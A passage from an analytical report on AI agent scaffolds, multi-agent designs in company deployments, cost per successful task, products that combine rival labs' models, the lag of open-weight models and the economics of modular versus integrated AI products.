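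On well-known software repair tasks, the benefit of elaborate scaffolds has mostly shrunk. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully by running ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode's lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle and almost zero for the strongest.

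The pattern reversed on harder tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent can run an existing program but can't see its code, and has to write a whole program from scratch that behaves the same way. Weaker models gained little from OpenCode, and only the newest benefited consistently. On the full benchmark, the strongest Qwen model scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. The same model gained less than 3 points from OpenCode on SWE-Bench Pro.

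The scaffold's contribution seems to move to harder tasks as models improve. The experiments on teams suggested the same rise and fall, which is another reason not to treat a fixed threshold such as 45% as the point where extra structure stops helping. Hu and colleagues also offer another explanation for the shrinking gains on software repair, which is that developers may have trained recent models specifically for such tasks.

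Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but found otherwise. GAIA asks questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On its harder questions, Opus 4.7 gained up to 28 points from more structured scaffolds, more than the smaller Claude models did. This evidence is weakened because the simple scaffold had different web tools from the two more structured ones, and because the 28 points leave out attempts that a software fault had spoiled. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gain. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful.

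### Tools and memory, or instructions about how to think

Some parts of a scaffold supply tools and memory, while others prescribe how the model should work. *Pairing Matters* (2026) distinguishes coding scaffolds that let the model choose each action from those that move it through fixed stages. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) expects the parts that manage context to outlast those that make up for a model's weaknesses, because any task longer than the context window needs some scaffold.

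Wang's group tested such parts by switching them off one at a time. Without summaries of earlier work, Qwen3.6's completion rate on hospital administration tasks in a web browser fell from 44% to about 5%, because its history overflowed the context limit in 67 of 72 attempts. Removing the tool for keeping a plan made no difference to Qwen3.6 on these tasks, but it cut the completion rate of OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, from 18% to about zero. Running out of context also stopped gpt-oss-120b. The researchers had set a low context limit of about 65,000 tokens so that summaries would matter. At the models' normal limits, the commercial scaffolds summarized in only 2–5% of attempts.

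Memory management can also lower an agent's score. On ProgramBench, Hu's group found that compressing the history lowered the scores of the two strongest models by 4 to 5 points, probably because it removed requirements that the agent needed later. Adding tools for reading, writing and finding files raised the same models' scores by 4 to 5 points.

The same study tried two kinds of subagent. Subagents named after the usual stages of software development, such as requirements analysis and architecture design, lowered scores. Scores rose by 4.5 to 5.9 points with subagents for three jobs that ProgramBench requires: studying the original program's behavior, comparing the new program with the original, and reviewing the final submission. This was the largest gain from any single part of the scaffold, although it took 30% to 54% more output tokens. Hand-written roles can therefore still help a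 strong model, at least when their author knows what the task requires.

Supervising every step is harder for a model. In one version of *Harness-Zero*, a second instance of the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it. When the reviewer had guidance learned from earlier attempts, the review raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 33% to 57%. Without that guidance, it did not improve DeepSeek's score and lowered the small Qwen model's from 16% to 12%. The small model replaced two-thirds of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

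## What companies deploy and what it costs them

Companies mostly deploy agents in tightly controlled workflows. Many of these systems use more than one model, but few resemble a team of specialists that divides up its own work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use, conducted between April and November 2025.

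### Several models, but fixed workflows

Of the 22 survey respondents who said whether their system used more than one model, 13 (59%) said it did. With so few responses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 77%. Half of the 20 interviewed teams also combined models.

Their reasons varied. One team sent simple subtasks to a small model and complex reasoning to a powerful one. Voice agents paired a language model with a text-to-speech model, and some scientific teams paired a chemistry model with a general one. Another team kept old models running because a newer model could break prompts and tests that depended on how the old ones behaved. In that last case, the models don't work together. The 59% therefore doesn't measure how many companies use multi-agent systems or buy from several developers.

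Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. One insurance AI agent, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. People had chosen these steps, and the agent decided how to do each one. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sutton would call fixed workflows hand design, but Pan and colleagues found that companies accepted less capability in return for control.

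Specialized models were uncommon. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models, typically the strongest they could get, because running them cost little compared with the experts whose time they saved. Fourteen did no further training, partly because they would have had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Five fine-tuned models, but four of those teams combined them with a general model. The survey also gives little sign of an open market of agents, since 92.5% of the systems mainly served people rather than other software.

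These figures may already understate how independently agents work. Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 interview, describes a change around December 2025, when models became able to turn a specification into finished code with little help. Cognition makes the programming agent Devin, whose share of the changes to the company's own code rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reports that business customers' usage grew more than tenfold from the start of the year to late May. This growth is strong evidence of demand for agents, but it is not evidence for using several on one job.

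Adoption is also weak evidence that a design works better than the alternatives. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback and comparing versions in live use. Companies also choose designs for convenience or because of contracts. Some had security policies that ruled out certain outside software, and a team handling medical records depended on its model provider's promise not to train on those records.

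Discounts, including promotional prices, may make a design worthwhile that would be too expensive at list price. Anthropic, for example, charged half price for Mythos 5.1 requests that could wait for batch processing. Some teams also choose a design because it sounds sophisticated, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026). The blog gu-log (2026) calls the anxiety behind such choices "Multi-Agent FOMO".

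### Why Cognition advised against teams, then built them

In June 2025, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Its central argument was that "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results", as quoted in LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*.

In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan gave the example of two agents building a copy of the game *Flappy Bird*, one making the background and the other making the bird. The first might produce scenery resembling *Super Mario* while the second produces a bird from a different game, so the parts don't fit even though each agent followed its instructions.

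Better instructions solve only some of this. An orchestrator can give both agents the user's full request and everything it has done so far, but once they work in parallel, neither can see the other's decisions. Suppose two agents write software for the bank, and one stores dates as text while the other stores them as numbers. Either format would be fine, but neither agent reports its choice because neither can tell that the other needs that information. The conflict appears only when someone combines the code.

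Yan preferred to have agents work one after another, so each could see what the previous one had done. The accumulated history eventually fills the context, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out the important parts. Yan made an exception for subagents that only read. If two of them search different folders, their reports may disagree, but there is no incompatible code to merge. Anthropic's Research system fits this exception, because its subagents gather information and a single agent writes the report.

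Ten months later, Yan wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent systems did work. Cognition described these as systems where several agents contribute intelligence but only one makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes the designs Cognition had deployed.

In one of them, a second agent reviews the code that Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58% of these are severe. The reviewer doesn't see Devin's history, so it has a short context and has to work out what the code does from the code itself. Anchan and Sen described the same benefit of a clean context. Devin then compares the reviewer's findings with what the user asked for and ignores those that don't apply. The bug count would be more informative if we also knew how many bugs Devin finds when it rereads its own work with the same number of tokens.

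Another design gives a small, fast model a "smart friend", a stronger model that it can query when it gets stuck. Cognition first paired its own SWE-1.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This saved time and money, but SWE-1.5 was bad at choosing when to query Claude and what to ask it. SWE-1.5's successor did better, but still not as well as Cognition wanted.

Pairing Claude with GPT worked better. ZenML reports that Cognition ran the two together in production and saw real gains in difficult situations. Routing depended on which of the two strong models was better at debugging, interpreting images or writing tests, rather than on whether a weak model could recognize its limits. This is direct evidence from a working product that rival companies' models can complement each other on one task. But ZenML's summary doesn't include the size of the gains, and using two frontier models loses much of the saving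 that made the smart friend attractive.

Cognition also lets one Devin manage others. According to *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), the manager divides a large job, gives each part to a Devin with its own virtual machine, and resolves conflicts between their results. Several agents can write at once here, although this seems to contradict the rule about a single writer, because the parts rarely depend on each other's decisions in the uses Cognition suggests, such as testing each page of an application separately or replacing an icon library one section at a time.

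Less structured cooperation went badly. Cognition let Devin create other Devins and message them freely. Latent Space reports that the result was chaotic and that one manager with isolated workers remained the most practical arrangement. In another experiment, Cognition built whole products with no code review and merged every change automatically. After about two weeks, one button might exist in ten slightly different versions, and changing its color meant finding them all. Cognition now considers networks of agents that negotiate with each other mostly a distraction. Mieczkowski and colleagues also found that self-organizing teams performed poorly.

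### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic has also become more specific about when teams are worth their cost. In January 2026, it warned that most developers don't need them. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that a team typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens go into giving several agents the same context, exchanging messages and summarizing results for handoffs. In April, Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest pattern that could work and watch for where it performs poorly.

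In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) went further and explained when to merge subagents back into the main agent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, describes the kind of system Anthropic criticizes, in which an orchestrator directs separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns, much like a company's organization chart. A different department builds each subagent. The subagents' jobs overlap, details are lost at handoffs, and each department improves its own part while nobody measures the overall result.

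Anthropic's alternative is one agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. The bank's agent would load its guide to reading filings when it reached the filings, instead of passing the filings to a permanent filings agent. In Anthropic's customer projects, this often worked better than a team of agents or one enormous prompt, and was usually cheaper and faster. One customer found it about twice as fast as its old multi-agent system. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic doesn't name the customers.

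Anthropic's advice to use fewer tokens deserves some trust because the company earns money from them. But the advice also partly serves its interests, since a system with one Claude agent has no role for a rival's model.

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and promoted it as its strongest lead agent, able to coordinate more than a thousand subagents. The two positions are compatible, because a thousand copies can shorten a job as large as the Fermat proof, but processing an invoice doesn't require a team of agents just because the company has an invoice department.

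Teams of agents can also have drawbacks that don't appear on the bill. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes an orchestrator that fetched a subagent's raw transcript. The company paid for those tokens once, but the transcript stayed in the orchestrator's context and could affect every later decision. An orchestrator that reads too much about its subagents' progress loses the clean context that was a main reason for using them.

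### Products that combine rivals' models

Microsoft sells one of the most prominent combinations, the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In March 2026, Researcher gained two features that use models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. With Critique, GPT plans the research and drafts a report, and Claude then reviews it. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Model Council, which gives the same question to GPT and Claude separately. The user gets both reports and a summary of where they agree and disagree.

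Only Critique has the models work together on one report. Council leaves the user to choose between the models' separate reports, and it may be hard to tell which is right. If GPT and Claude give the bank different debt figures for the merged company, an analyst still has to check the filings, but the disagreement shows which figure to look up.

TestingCatalog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot gets Critique and Council modes* reports that on the DRACO benchmark, Critique scored 13.88% higher than Perplexity's research system running Claude Opus 4.6. The products differ in more than the number of models, so the gain may come from Microsoft's search tools or prompts. Repeating the test with a second instance of GPT replacing Claude as the reviewer would show how much Claude adds.

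Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reports that Critique runs by default when the user leaves the model choice on automatic. Heavy use would therefore not show that users prefer two models. Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* explains that the feature was at first limited to customers with a premium license who had joined the company's early-access program. Microsoft may also have reasons besides quality for offering it, such as depending less on OpenAI.

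OpenRouter's Fusion and Sakana AI's Fugu also combine different developers' models on one request. But when a customer uses a marketplace like OpenRouter to send programming questions to one developer's model and translations to another's, each model works alone.

### Large and small models from one supplier

A company can also combine models from a single supplier. In October 2025, Claude Code began using the small Haiku 4.5 model for its Explore subagent, which searches a codebase. Willison noted at the time that when users chose Haiku as their default, Claude Code used the larger Sonnet 4.5 to plan and Haiku to carry out the plan.

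Anthropic has since changed the first of these arrangements. According to its documentation, Explore now normally uses the same model as the main conversation, though never a model above Opus on Anthropic's own service. Users can still choose Haiku to save money. The default has therefore moved from a cheap specialist toward a copy of the main model, even for reading, the easiest job to divide.

A cheap model can also consult an expensive one, much like Cognition's smart friend. *Advisor Strategy Boosts Performance While Slashing Costs* reports that Sonnet scored 72% on a programming benchmark when it could consult Opus and 70% alone, and that the pair cost 11% less than Sonnet alone. Those figures imply a cost per solved task about 13% lower. The two-point gain is small, but customers would benefit from the lower cost even if the scores were equal.

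Some applications switch models for safety rather than to save money. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question, most Claude applications automatically send it to Opus 4.8 if it is about cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if it is about biology. Customers who think they are buying one frontier model may therefore get answers from several.

Companies also use specialist models trained for one narrow job. Cognition and a partner company used reinforcement learning to train SWE-check, a model that detects bugs. It matched Opus 4.6 on Cognition's internal tests and ran about ten times as fast. Cosine trained smaller orchestrator and worker models for customers who can't send their code to an outside service, and so may be unable to use the best frontier model at any price. ZenML reports that Cosine's system improved its score on a freelance programming benchmark by 31% and can run on as few as four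 H100 chips.

### Cost per successful task

The price of a token says little about which system is cheapest, because systems use different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates. A better measure is

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* lists Sonnet 5 at $3 for input and $15 for output.

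The example below uses these prices and Fable's score, but the token counts and the other two success rates are invented. The first system is one Fable agent that reads 500,000 tokens for $4 and writes 100,000 for another $4, so an attempt costs $8. The second is a team of Fable copies that uses four times as many tokens. In the third, Sonnet does the work, Fable reviews it, and Sonnet revises it once. Sonnet reads 600,000 tokens and writes 120,000 for $3.60, and Fable reads 100,000 and writes 15,000 for $1.40.

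| System | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Fable agent | $8 | 49.1% | $16.29 |
| Team of Fable copies | $32 | 60% | $53.33 |
| Sonnet with a Fable reviewer | $5 | 42% | $11.90 |

Even if the team never failed, it would cost $32 per success, which is more than the single agent costs. A system that costs four times as much per attempt needs four times the success rate to break even, which is impossible when the single agent already succeeds more than a quarter of the time. If a team uses 3 to 10 times the tokens, as Anthropic estimates, a team of copies can be cheaper per success only on tasks where one agent succeeds less than a third of the time, or less than a tenth at the upper end of the estimate.

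The cheap worker, Sonnet, has a much easier target. With a reviewer, it costs less per solved task than the single Fable agent if it solves more than 31% of tasks. But it also has to compete with Anthropic's other models. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the same benchmark, so it would also cost less per solved task than the single Fable agent if an attempt cost less than $7.41. Opus 5.5 needs no orchestration, and Anthropic recommends starting with it for most everyday coding.

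The example leaves out caching, which lowers the price of text that a model has already processed. Oz explains that an agent resends its whole conversation at every step, so input cost grows roughly with the square of the session's length. If each step adds the same amount of text, one agent working for 100 steps processes about nine times as much input as a team of ten agents working for ten steps each. But Fable 5.2 charges only $0.20 per million tokens for cached text, a fortieth of the normal price. If all the repeated text comes from the cache, the single agent's input costs only about twice as much as the team's, and that doesn't count the added cost of the team's handoffs.

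Caching can save thousands of dollars on a large project. According to course slides from UT Austin, the 16 agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. At Fable 5.2's list prices, those tokens would cost $21,600 without caching and about $7,600 if nine-tenths of the input came from the cache, not counting any charge for storing text there.

Cost per success also counts only the tokens spent on a failed job, but someone may have to repair the work. Over 100 jobs, the single Fable agent costs $300 more than Sonnet with a reviewer and succeeds on about seven more, so each extra success costs about $42. The team costs $2,400 more than the single Fable agent and succeeds on about 11 more jobs, or about $220 for each extra success.

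With these numbers, Sonnet with a reviewer is the best choice if a failure costs the company less than $42. The single agent is best between $42 and $220, and the team is best above that. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, these thresholds equal about 25 minutes and a little over two hours of repairs. The companies that told Pan and colleagues that model costs were negligible next to expert labor may have good reason to pay for a team on difficult work, even though it costs more per success.

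## Whether separate suppliers could win the market without mandates

A bank that has Claude write a report and GPT review it already buys from two suppliers, but separate suppliers could win the whole market in three senses, some stronger than others. They win on volume if most tasks pass through systems that combine models or agents from several companies. They win on capability if those systems also produce the best available results, so that anyone who wants those results has to use one. They win on revenue if independent suppliers, meaning companies other than the few laboratories that train frontier models, keep most of what customers pay. Winning without mandates means that no law or agreement requires or subsidizes the distributed design.

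A win in one sense doesn't guarantee a win in the others. Suppose the bank sends 900 small jobs a month to a mixed pool at 2 cents each, and 100 merger reports to one laboratory's team of agents at $10 each. The pool handles 90% of the tasks but earns only $18 of the $1,018 the bank spends. A combined system could also have the best scores and still pass most of its revenue to the laboratories whose models it uses.

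### Cheap models for routine work

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a single frontier model is a one-size-fits-all solution that is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, because the extra quality rarely justifies the extra price. Businesses therefore often choose cheaper models that are good enough. They expect this demand to support countless specialized agents, along with routers that send each task to a suitable one. They also think specialists might stay slightly cheaper even if frontier models became much cheaper.

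Suppose the bank extracts figures from 10,000 filings a month, and each filing requires 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At list prices, Fable 5.2 would cost $1,800. Fugu Max, which Sakana AI sells for $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, would cost $430. If both get the figures right, the bank has no reason to pay for Fable. But Anthropic's own Sonnet 5 would cost $675, so the bank can get about four-fifths of the saving without changing supplier.

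*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, makes a similar case. It observes that most agents send every request to one large general model, although many requests are fairly simple. It proposes using small models instead and outlines how a company could switch an existing agent to them. NVIDIA has an interest in this outcome, since it sells chips to anyone who runs models and gives away its own Nemotron models.

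A survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), recommends using small models by default and large ones as a fallback for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgment and synthesizing long documents. It argues that an agent that calls tools and fills in structured forms is usually limited by coordination and by getting data in and out, not by the model's knowledge.

These arguments make a win on volume plausible, because simple requests greatly outnumber hard ones. However, they support small models in general, which every large laboratory also sells, so they give independent suppliers no particular advantage. They also depend on buyers caring about the cost of tokens, and most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed did not.

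### Will combinations always beat single models?

Andrew Trask, who leads the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined, makes a much bolder claim in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* (June 2026): from now on, the most capable system will always be a combination of weaker models. Different models make different mistakes, so combining their outputs cancels out some of the mistakes. Trask also describes a "hydra effect", in which each stronger new model joins the network of models and strengthens it, much as the early internet absorbed each new mainframe computer.

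The result behind the essay came from OpenRouter's Fusion. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, by Brian Thomas of OpenRouter, reports tests on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, each graded by a judge model against about 39 criteria. In each combination below, the listed models answered separately and Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |
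| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 and a second Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |

The combination of three cheap models scored close to Fable 5 at half the cost. Fable 5's filters blocked seven tasks, so its scores cover only the other 93.

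Most of the gain didn't require a second supplier. Combining Opus with itself raised its score by 6.7 points, and replacing the second Opus with GPT-5.5 added only another 2.1. Thomas didn't combine Fable 5 with itself, the most important comparison for Trask's claim. If Fable gained 3.7 points that way, it would match the best mixed team, and Anthropic could sell the combined system without another supplier.

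An earlier version of the test also counts against Trask's prediction that adding more models would keep raising the score. Thomas (2026), in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, found in May that adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 changed the score from 66.0% to 65.9%. Gemini helped on academic questions but hurt on general knowledge. In June, adding it to the newer Opus raised the score by 0.7 points.

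The two versions also show how much the gain from combining models depends on the test setup. In May, the best of the three cheap models scored 42.0% alone, and the three together scored 63.8%. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro alone scored 60.3%, up from 40.6%, and the three together scored 64.7%. The gain over the best member fell from about 22 points to about 4, even though the June combination used Opus to write its answers.

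Thomas is more cautious than Trask. The launch notes warn that Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for Fable 5, because DRACO has no long tasks, which are Fable's strength. They also say that Fusion often takes two to three times as long as a standard call.

Another weakness of the hydra effect is that a network can only absorb a model if the model's owner sells it to the network. A reader commenting on Trask's essay asked what would happen if laboratories prohibited customers from blending their models with others.

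### Buyers who want a second supplier

Some buyers might choose a combined system even if it were no better, because they don't want to depend on one company. Sakana AI built its launch of Fugu around this concern after US export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June. It called reliance on one company's models for infrastructure, finance or government a "material vulnerability", and promised that Fugu would route around any provider that restricted access.

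At launch, this was only a partial hedge. The three worker models that Sakana AI named all came from American companies, so a US order covering every American frontier model would have removed all three. Open-weight models offer better protection because anyone can download them, and nobody can take back a copy that a company already has. The pool of open and specialized models that Sakana AI described in September should therefore be less exposed to such an order.

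But a combined system adds another supplier that can become unavailable. Sakana AI doesn't sell Fugu in the European Union while it works to comply with data protection rules there. Only the ordinary Fugu lets customers exclude particular models. Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max have fixed pools, although large customers can ask for a special arrangement. The bank could get much of the same protection by opening accounts with two laboratories and writing software to switch between them.

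The export controls did not require anyone to use a distributed system, so any sales they prompted still count as sales without a mandate. But a government decision created that demand, which may fade if access becomes dependable again, and Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 by November.

An independent seller has another advantage that doesn't depend on politics. Anthropic has little reason to send a customer's question to GPT, even when GPT would answer it better. An orchestrator with no frontier model of its own can choose neutrally among workers, as long as its prices don't give it a reason to favor some of them.

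### Fugu's prices and its suppliers

Until January 5, 2027, Sakana AI charges the worker's standard rate for a request to the ordinary Fugu that uses one worker. If a request uses several, the company charges a single rate based on the top-tier model involved. If Sakana AI itself pays standard rates, it keeps nothing from single-worker requests and can lose money on the others if the workers use more tokens than it bills.

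After that date, Fugu will cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, whichever workers it uses, with higher rates for contexts of 272,000 tokens or more. At the standard rates, a customer would pay $1.00 for a request that uses 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. The table shows how much of that would be left after paying for one worker at list price. The token counts and the open model's prices are invented, and Sakana AI has not said that these workers are in the pool.

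| Worker | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Worker's cost | Left for Sakana AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1.60 | −$0.60 |
| Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Open model | $1 / $3 | $0.16 | $0.84 |

If Fugu chose only between Fable and Sonnet, Sakana AI would lose money once Fable handled more than 40% of such requests, even before paying for the orchestrator. Volume discounts would raise that threshold. A fixed price protects customers from changes in the workers' prices by moving that risk to Sakana AI. It also gives Sakana AI a financial reason to prefer cheap workers, and customers can't check which workers it used.

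This makes it hard for any orchestrator that relies on frontier models to win on revenue. In the Sonnet case, 60% of the customer's payment goes to Anthropic. An orchestrator keeps more when it uses open models, but its competitors can use them too. Within days of Fusion's launch, vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) described an open-source version that works in much the same way. A trained orchestrator such as Fugu is harder to copy, but Sakana AI has to keep updating it as new frontier models appear.

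Suppliers can change their terms as well as their prices. Wong records in a collection of notes on AI that in April 2026 Anthropic barred Pro and Max subscribers from using their plans through outside agent frameworks. Heavy automated use can make these flat-price plans unprofitable, so the change is weak evidence that Anthropic would refuse customers who pay by the token. OpenRouter was able to include Fable 5 itself in a Fusion test.

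Laboratories also have different incentives to join a pool. A laboratory that trails its rivals gains sales by joining, while one with a clear lead gives up more because the pool lets customers combine its best model with cheaper ones. A pool would therefore probably have the most trouble getting the best model when that model's lead is largest, though no laboratory has yet tested this openly.

A pool of models can fall behind even when suppliers are willing. Fable 5.1 is probably missing from Fugu Ultra v2's pool because it came out a few days after the system's training data ended on August 28, 2026. But Sakana AI was still selling the version with the August cutoff in late 2026, although it expects an update to take only about two weeks.

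### What laboratories can keep to themselves

Laboratories can also build orchestration themselves, as Anthropic did when it trained Fable 5.2 to direct a thousand copies of itself. They can train the orchestrator and its workers together, and they see how customers respond to both. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that this feedback could help closed models pull ahead of open-weight ones if laboratories use it directly for reinforcement learning. Sakana AI also improves Fugu with data from customers who haven't opted out, but it can't use that data to retrain another company's model.

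A laboratory can also use its unreleased models, such as Mythos Preview, while an outside pool is limited to models that anyone can buy. Trask's claim is about the most capable AI system in the world, so the comparison has to include unreleased models.

That narrower frontier still matters commercially, because customers can't buy unreleased models either. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, explains that laboratories recover a significant share of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A laboratory that withholds its best model gives up that revenue, so it has reason to do so only if it gains more from using the model internally, or if safety or the law requires it.

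### The open-weight gap

If the few months after a release are so valuable, it matters how quickly open-weight models catch up with the frontier. They are also the only strong worker models that their developers can't withdraw or reprice, so their lag behind the frontier limits how well an orchestrator can perform without its rivals' permission.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched each open model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. The proprietary Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these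 scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months since January 2026 on its own index, and a score gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry puts the best open model further back on cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what customers would experience if their work is unfamiliar to the model.

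Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on METR's time horizon, which doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 raised to the power 4.4/5.5). Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours. That is generous, because an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon.

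Mozilla estimates that the horizon of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up on this measure in about 11 months. Such projections could easily be wrong, and the lag has shrunk and then grown before. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

Even if open models stayed three to six months behind closed ones, they would still have a large market. According to Interconnects, costs fall dramatically once a permissively licensed open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. On this account, open models take over one kind of work after another but never the newest and best paid. Separate suppliers would then tend to handle more work than the laboratories but earn less revenue.

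### When modular products beat integrated ones

Economists have studied a similar contest in the computer industry. In the mid-1980s, Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark began to investigate how Sun, a workstation maker, could do so well while outsourcing key components. They concluded that a modular system's advantage is that people can mix and match components to get the most valuable combination.

Suppose two companies each sell a search agent, a document parser, a calculator and a report writer. If the parts work together, a bank can take the better of each pair. Otherwise it has to choose between two complete systems. Assume that a system's quality is the sum of its parts' quality, and that each part's quality varies independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The better of two parts is then on average 5.6 points above the mean, and four such choices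 add up to 22.6 points. A complete system has a standard deviation of 20 points, so choosing the better of two gains only 11.3. Mixing therefore gains 11.3 points more, and is better overall if connecting parts from different companies loses less than that.

In general, the benefit of choosing part by part grows with the square root of the number of parts. But this depends on the companies having different strengths. If one company made the best version of every part, the bank would buy all four from it and gain nothing by mixing. General models make this more likely, because the same training improves search, calculation and writing together. Fugu's three named workers led on different benchmarks, but choosing the best one for each benchmark would have raised the average by only 2.3 points over GPT-5.5's.

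Baldwin later wrote that dividing a design into modules creates "thin crossing points", where little has to pass between the parts and buying from outside costs little. Competitors can enter there, and integrated companies may split apart. Baldwin recounts how Andy Grove, who ran Intel, described such a shift in computer manufacturing, from companies such as IBM and DEC, which did everything, to separate layers of companies making chips, computers, operating systems and applications.

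AI already has one simple interface, between a program and the model it uses. The program sends text and gets text back, and with OpenRouter a developer can change the model by changing one line of code. But nobody can buy a model's knowledge of law from one company and its arithmetic from another, because training has mixed them together. The frontier model is therefore an integrated product that sells well as a module in other companies' systems.

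Clayton Christensen's theory predicts when modular products will win. Stratechery's *AI Integration and Modularization* explains that integrated products have the advantage while performance is not yet good enough for customers, because standard interfaces limit how engineers can improve it. Once performance is good enough, customers care more about price and customization, and modular products win. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* gives the example of desktop computers in the 1990s, when Apple's integrated design went from a strength to a disadvantage.

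Some commentators think AI has reached that point. crawdp argues in *Why Open Source Eventually Wins the AI Market* that models are becoming interchangeable components, and cites Kimi K2.6, an open model that beat Opus and GPT-5.4 on a hard programming benchmark. One benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Fable 5 came out soon afterward.

The theory fits AI reasonably well when applied to each kind of task separately. Many models are good enough at extracting revenue from a filing, so the bank can choose on price. Not many can write the whole merger report well enough, so the bank will pay for a better one. But demand changes faster than it did for desktop computers. As models improve, customers give them harder work, so the performance they need keeps rising. The theory could therefore be right about every individual task while integrated laboratories keep earning most of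 the money from new ones.

Apple's later history suggests that the end of that process is hard to predict. The Christensen Institute says that smartphones gave integrated design the advantage again, and it predicted that less integrated makers would increasingly win Apple's customers. But Apple has remained integrated and extremely profitable.

Christensen also argued that when one layer becomes a commodity, profits move to an adjacent layer. Faster Than Normal, a business strategy site, summarizes this as the "law of conservation of attractive profits." In the standard example, IBM's personal computer, much of the profit went to Intel, which supplied the chip, and Microsoft, which supplied the operating system. If models became commodities, orchestrators would be obvious candidates to profit, but simple orchestration is easy to copy. Suppliers that own something scarce, such as the company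 with thousands of private loan contracts, seem better placed to keep their revenue.

### What could tip the balance

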